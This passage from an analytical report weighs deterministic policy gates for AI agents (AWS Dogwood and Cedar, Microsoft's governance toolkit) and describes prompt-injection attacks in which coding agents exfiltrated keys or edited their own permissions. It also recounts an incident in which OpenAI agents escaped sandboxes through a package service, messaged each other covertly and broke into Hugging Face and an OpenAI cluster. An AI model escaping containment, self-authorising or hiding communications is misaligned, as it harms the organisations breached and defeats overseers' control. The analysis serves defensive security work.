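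A Dogwood rule in AgentCore also uses the history of only one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session ID and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a per-session limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". The limit can still constrain the model if ordinary software assigns the ID and the model can't change it. Even then, the $5,000 cap applies to each session separately, and no condition can use events from more than 24 hours ago.

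Cedar's analysis tools don't support the temporal conditions that rely on this memory. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language so that plain Cedar policies would remain analysable. If a customer writes a budget rule that can never apply, no automatic proof will reveal it. Ray's results suggest that some of this loss is avoidable, because a simple cap per calendar day can still be checked automatically. However, Dogwood's rolling windows fall outside the class for which Ray proved that such a check always works.

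AWS also plans to add liveness rules, which are rules about what must eventually happen. A gate that must decide on each call immediately can't enforce them.

AgentCore Policy runs Dogwood as a service, but AWS describes the open-source reference interpreter as suitable only for exploring and testing the language. A production version needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, because a false log entry can change a decision as easily as a false rule can. AWS has since released an engine for running Dogwood locally.

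### Vendors' claims and the missing field data

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit checks an agent's actions from inside the software that runs the agent. A third-party guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, summarises the project's documentation. The toolkit intercepts tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, and developers can write rules in Cedar or two other languages. If evaluating a rule causes an error, the toolkit denies the action. It doesn't enforce rules at the operating-system level, so the documentation recommends running agents in separate containers. The toolkit was still in public preview in 2026.

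The guide also gives a median decision time of 0.012 milliseconds for a single rule and reports that 0.00% of policy violations got through in benchmarks. The violation rate confirms that the engine works, since a correct engine blocks every call its rules forbid. It doesn't cover harmful calls that the rules permit or actions that never reach the toolkit.

The evidence for these products varies a great deal in kind:

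| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Cedar's decision rule has the properties AWS describes | Proofs about the Lean model |
| The production code matches the model | Daily random tests by AWS |
| Cedar is at least 28 times faster than two other policy languages, OpenFGA and Rego | Its developers' measurements on three example applications |
| Automatic checks make generated Cedar rules more accurate | AWS's statement, without figures |
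| No policy violations get past Microsoft's toolkit | Benchmarks reported by the project |
| How often deployed gates block calls, stop harmless ones or miss attacks | No public figures |

The last row shows the most important gap. Neither AWS nor Microsoft appears to have published field data of this kind. AWS gives customers performance metrics and a log-only mode, which records what a policy would decide without blocking anything. Customers could use that mode to estimate false blocks, but someone would have to review the calls the policy would have blocked to see which were harmless. Because the mode blocks nothing, the log also wouldn't show how agents react to blocks.

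The closest public figures to error rates for fixed rules are Anthropic's for Auto Mode, which come from employees' real tool calls. They measure a classifier's judgement, so they can't be used to estimate those rates.

### Eleven attacks, analysed afterwards

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and several coding agents. In each case, outside content led the agent to do something its user didn't want.

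Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but one of the commands it exempted could also send data out. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read stored keys and send them to an attacker. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit the file that held its own permissions, so an injected instruction could make it authorise its own commands.

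Both products had deterministic rules. Claude Code's rule was too permissive, and Amp let its agent change the rules meant to restrain it, which violates Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. The attacks are evidence against careless deterministic checks as well as against trusting the model.

The paper assigns each attack to one or more security principles that it violated. Its overview and its descriptions of the individual cases don't quite agree:

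| Principle violated | Attacks, by the overview | Attacks, by the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege (no more access than the task needs) | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance of trusted components | 2 | 3 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 | 1 |

The discrepancies are small, but they show how much the classification depends on judgement. Information flow also gets a perfect score partly because the paper defines it broadly. The definition covers both secrets that leave the system and untrusted text that influences actions, and every successful prompt injection involves the second.

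The analysis is retrospective, and its authors advocate the approach it supports. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also listed as an author affiliation on the paper. Nobody reran the attacks against a product that followed the principles. The analysis also didn't include a search for attacks that the principles would have missed, so it can't be used to estimate what share of real attacks a gate would stop.

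Some of the proposed repairs are simple, such as preventing an agent from changing its own security settings. Others depend on solving problems that, according to the paper, are still open. For example, nobody can list in advance every web address that is safe for Copilot. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that even a good list of destinations can't stop an agent from sending too much information to an approved service.

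### Whether capable models will defeat the gate

Critics of deterministic enforcement argue that a sufficiently capable agent will find weaknesses in whatever confines it. Their main evidence is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a shared package service and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

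OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced some of their safeguards for the test. During training in May, agents had already begun leaving each other messages in the package service and making it send internet requests for them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not learn of its significance.

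OpenAI then closed one known route and rebuilt the service. According to its timeline, it completed the rebuild on July 8, and the agents made their next unauthorised connection to the internet the same day. Over the following days, agents looking for answers to their test tasks entered Hugging Face's systems, and they later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No human attacker directed them. A security alert on July 19 led to the investigation that connected the events.

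*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that mediation was incomplete, because the package service could make unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf. The service also gave supposedly isolated agents a place to exchange messages. On this view, the boundary was badly drawn, and the incident doesn't show that boundaries are useless.

The theorems assume complete mediation, so the incident doesn't contradict them. But a defender of containment could explain almost any escape this way afterwards. The disagreement is about whether engineers can find every escape route before a capable agent does. The incident supports the critics on that question, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents still got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

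Even so, a better-designed gate would probably do better. The package service became part of the trusted computing base once the sandbox relied on it, but it was a large, general-purpose program, nothing like the small, analysable component that Anderson called for. A service that could only deliver files from a fixed list would give attackers far less to exploit.

That remedy is harder to apply to everyday assistants, which need shared channels to be useful. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that email, Slack and shared documents could play the same role as the package service. Agents could then pass harmful instructions to one another even if each ran in its own sandbox.

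The reduced safeguards make the incident harder to interpret. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. Even a reduction that large leaves some risk, and a model with greater access can do more damage when it fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes that failures have become less likely but their potential damage keeps growing.

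Monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is retrospective, and OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its investigation based on what it learned from the incident. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

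One incident is enough to disprove the claim that blocking an agent's direct connections will contain it. It can't show how often capable agents escape, because that would also require a count of comparable runs that stayed contained. Nor can it show which design works better, because these agents never faced a gate that reliably checked the package service's outgoing requests. Sistla and colleagues' test of Tether against an agent trying to evade it is closer to the comparison needed, but the test was small.
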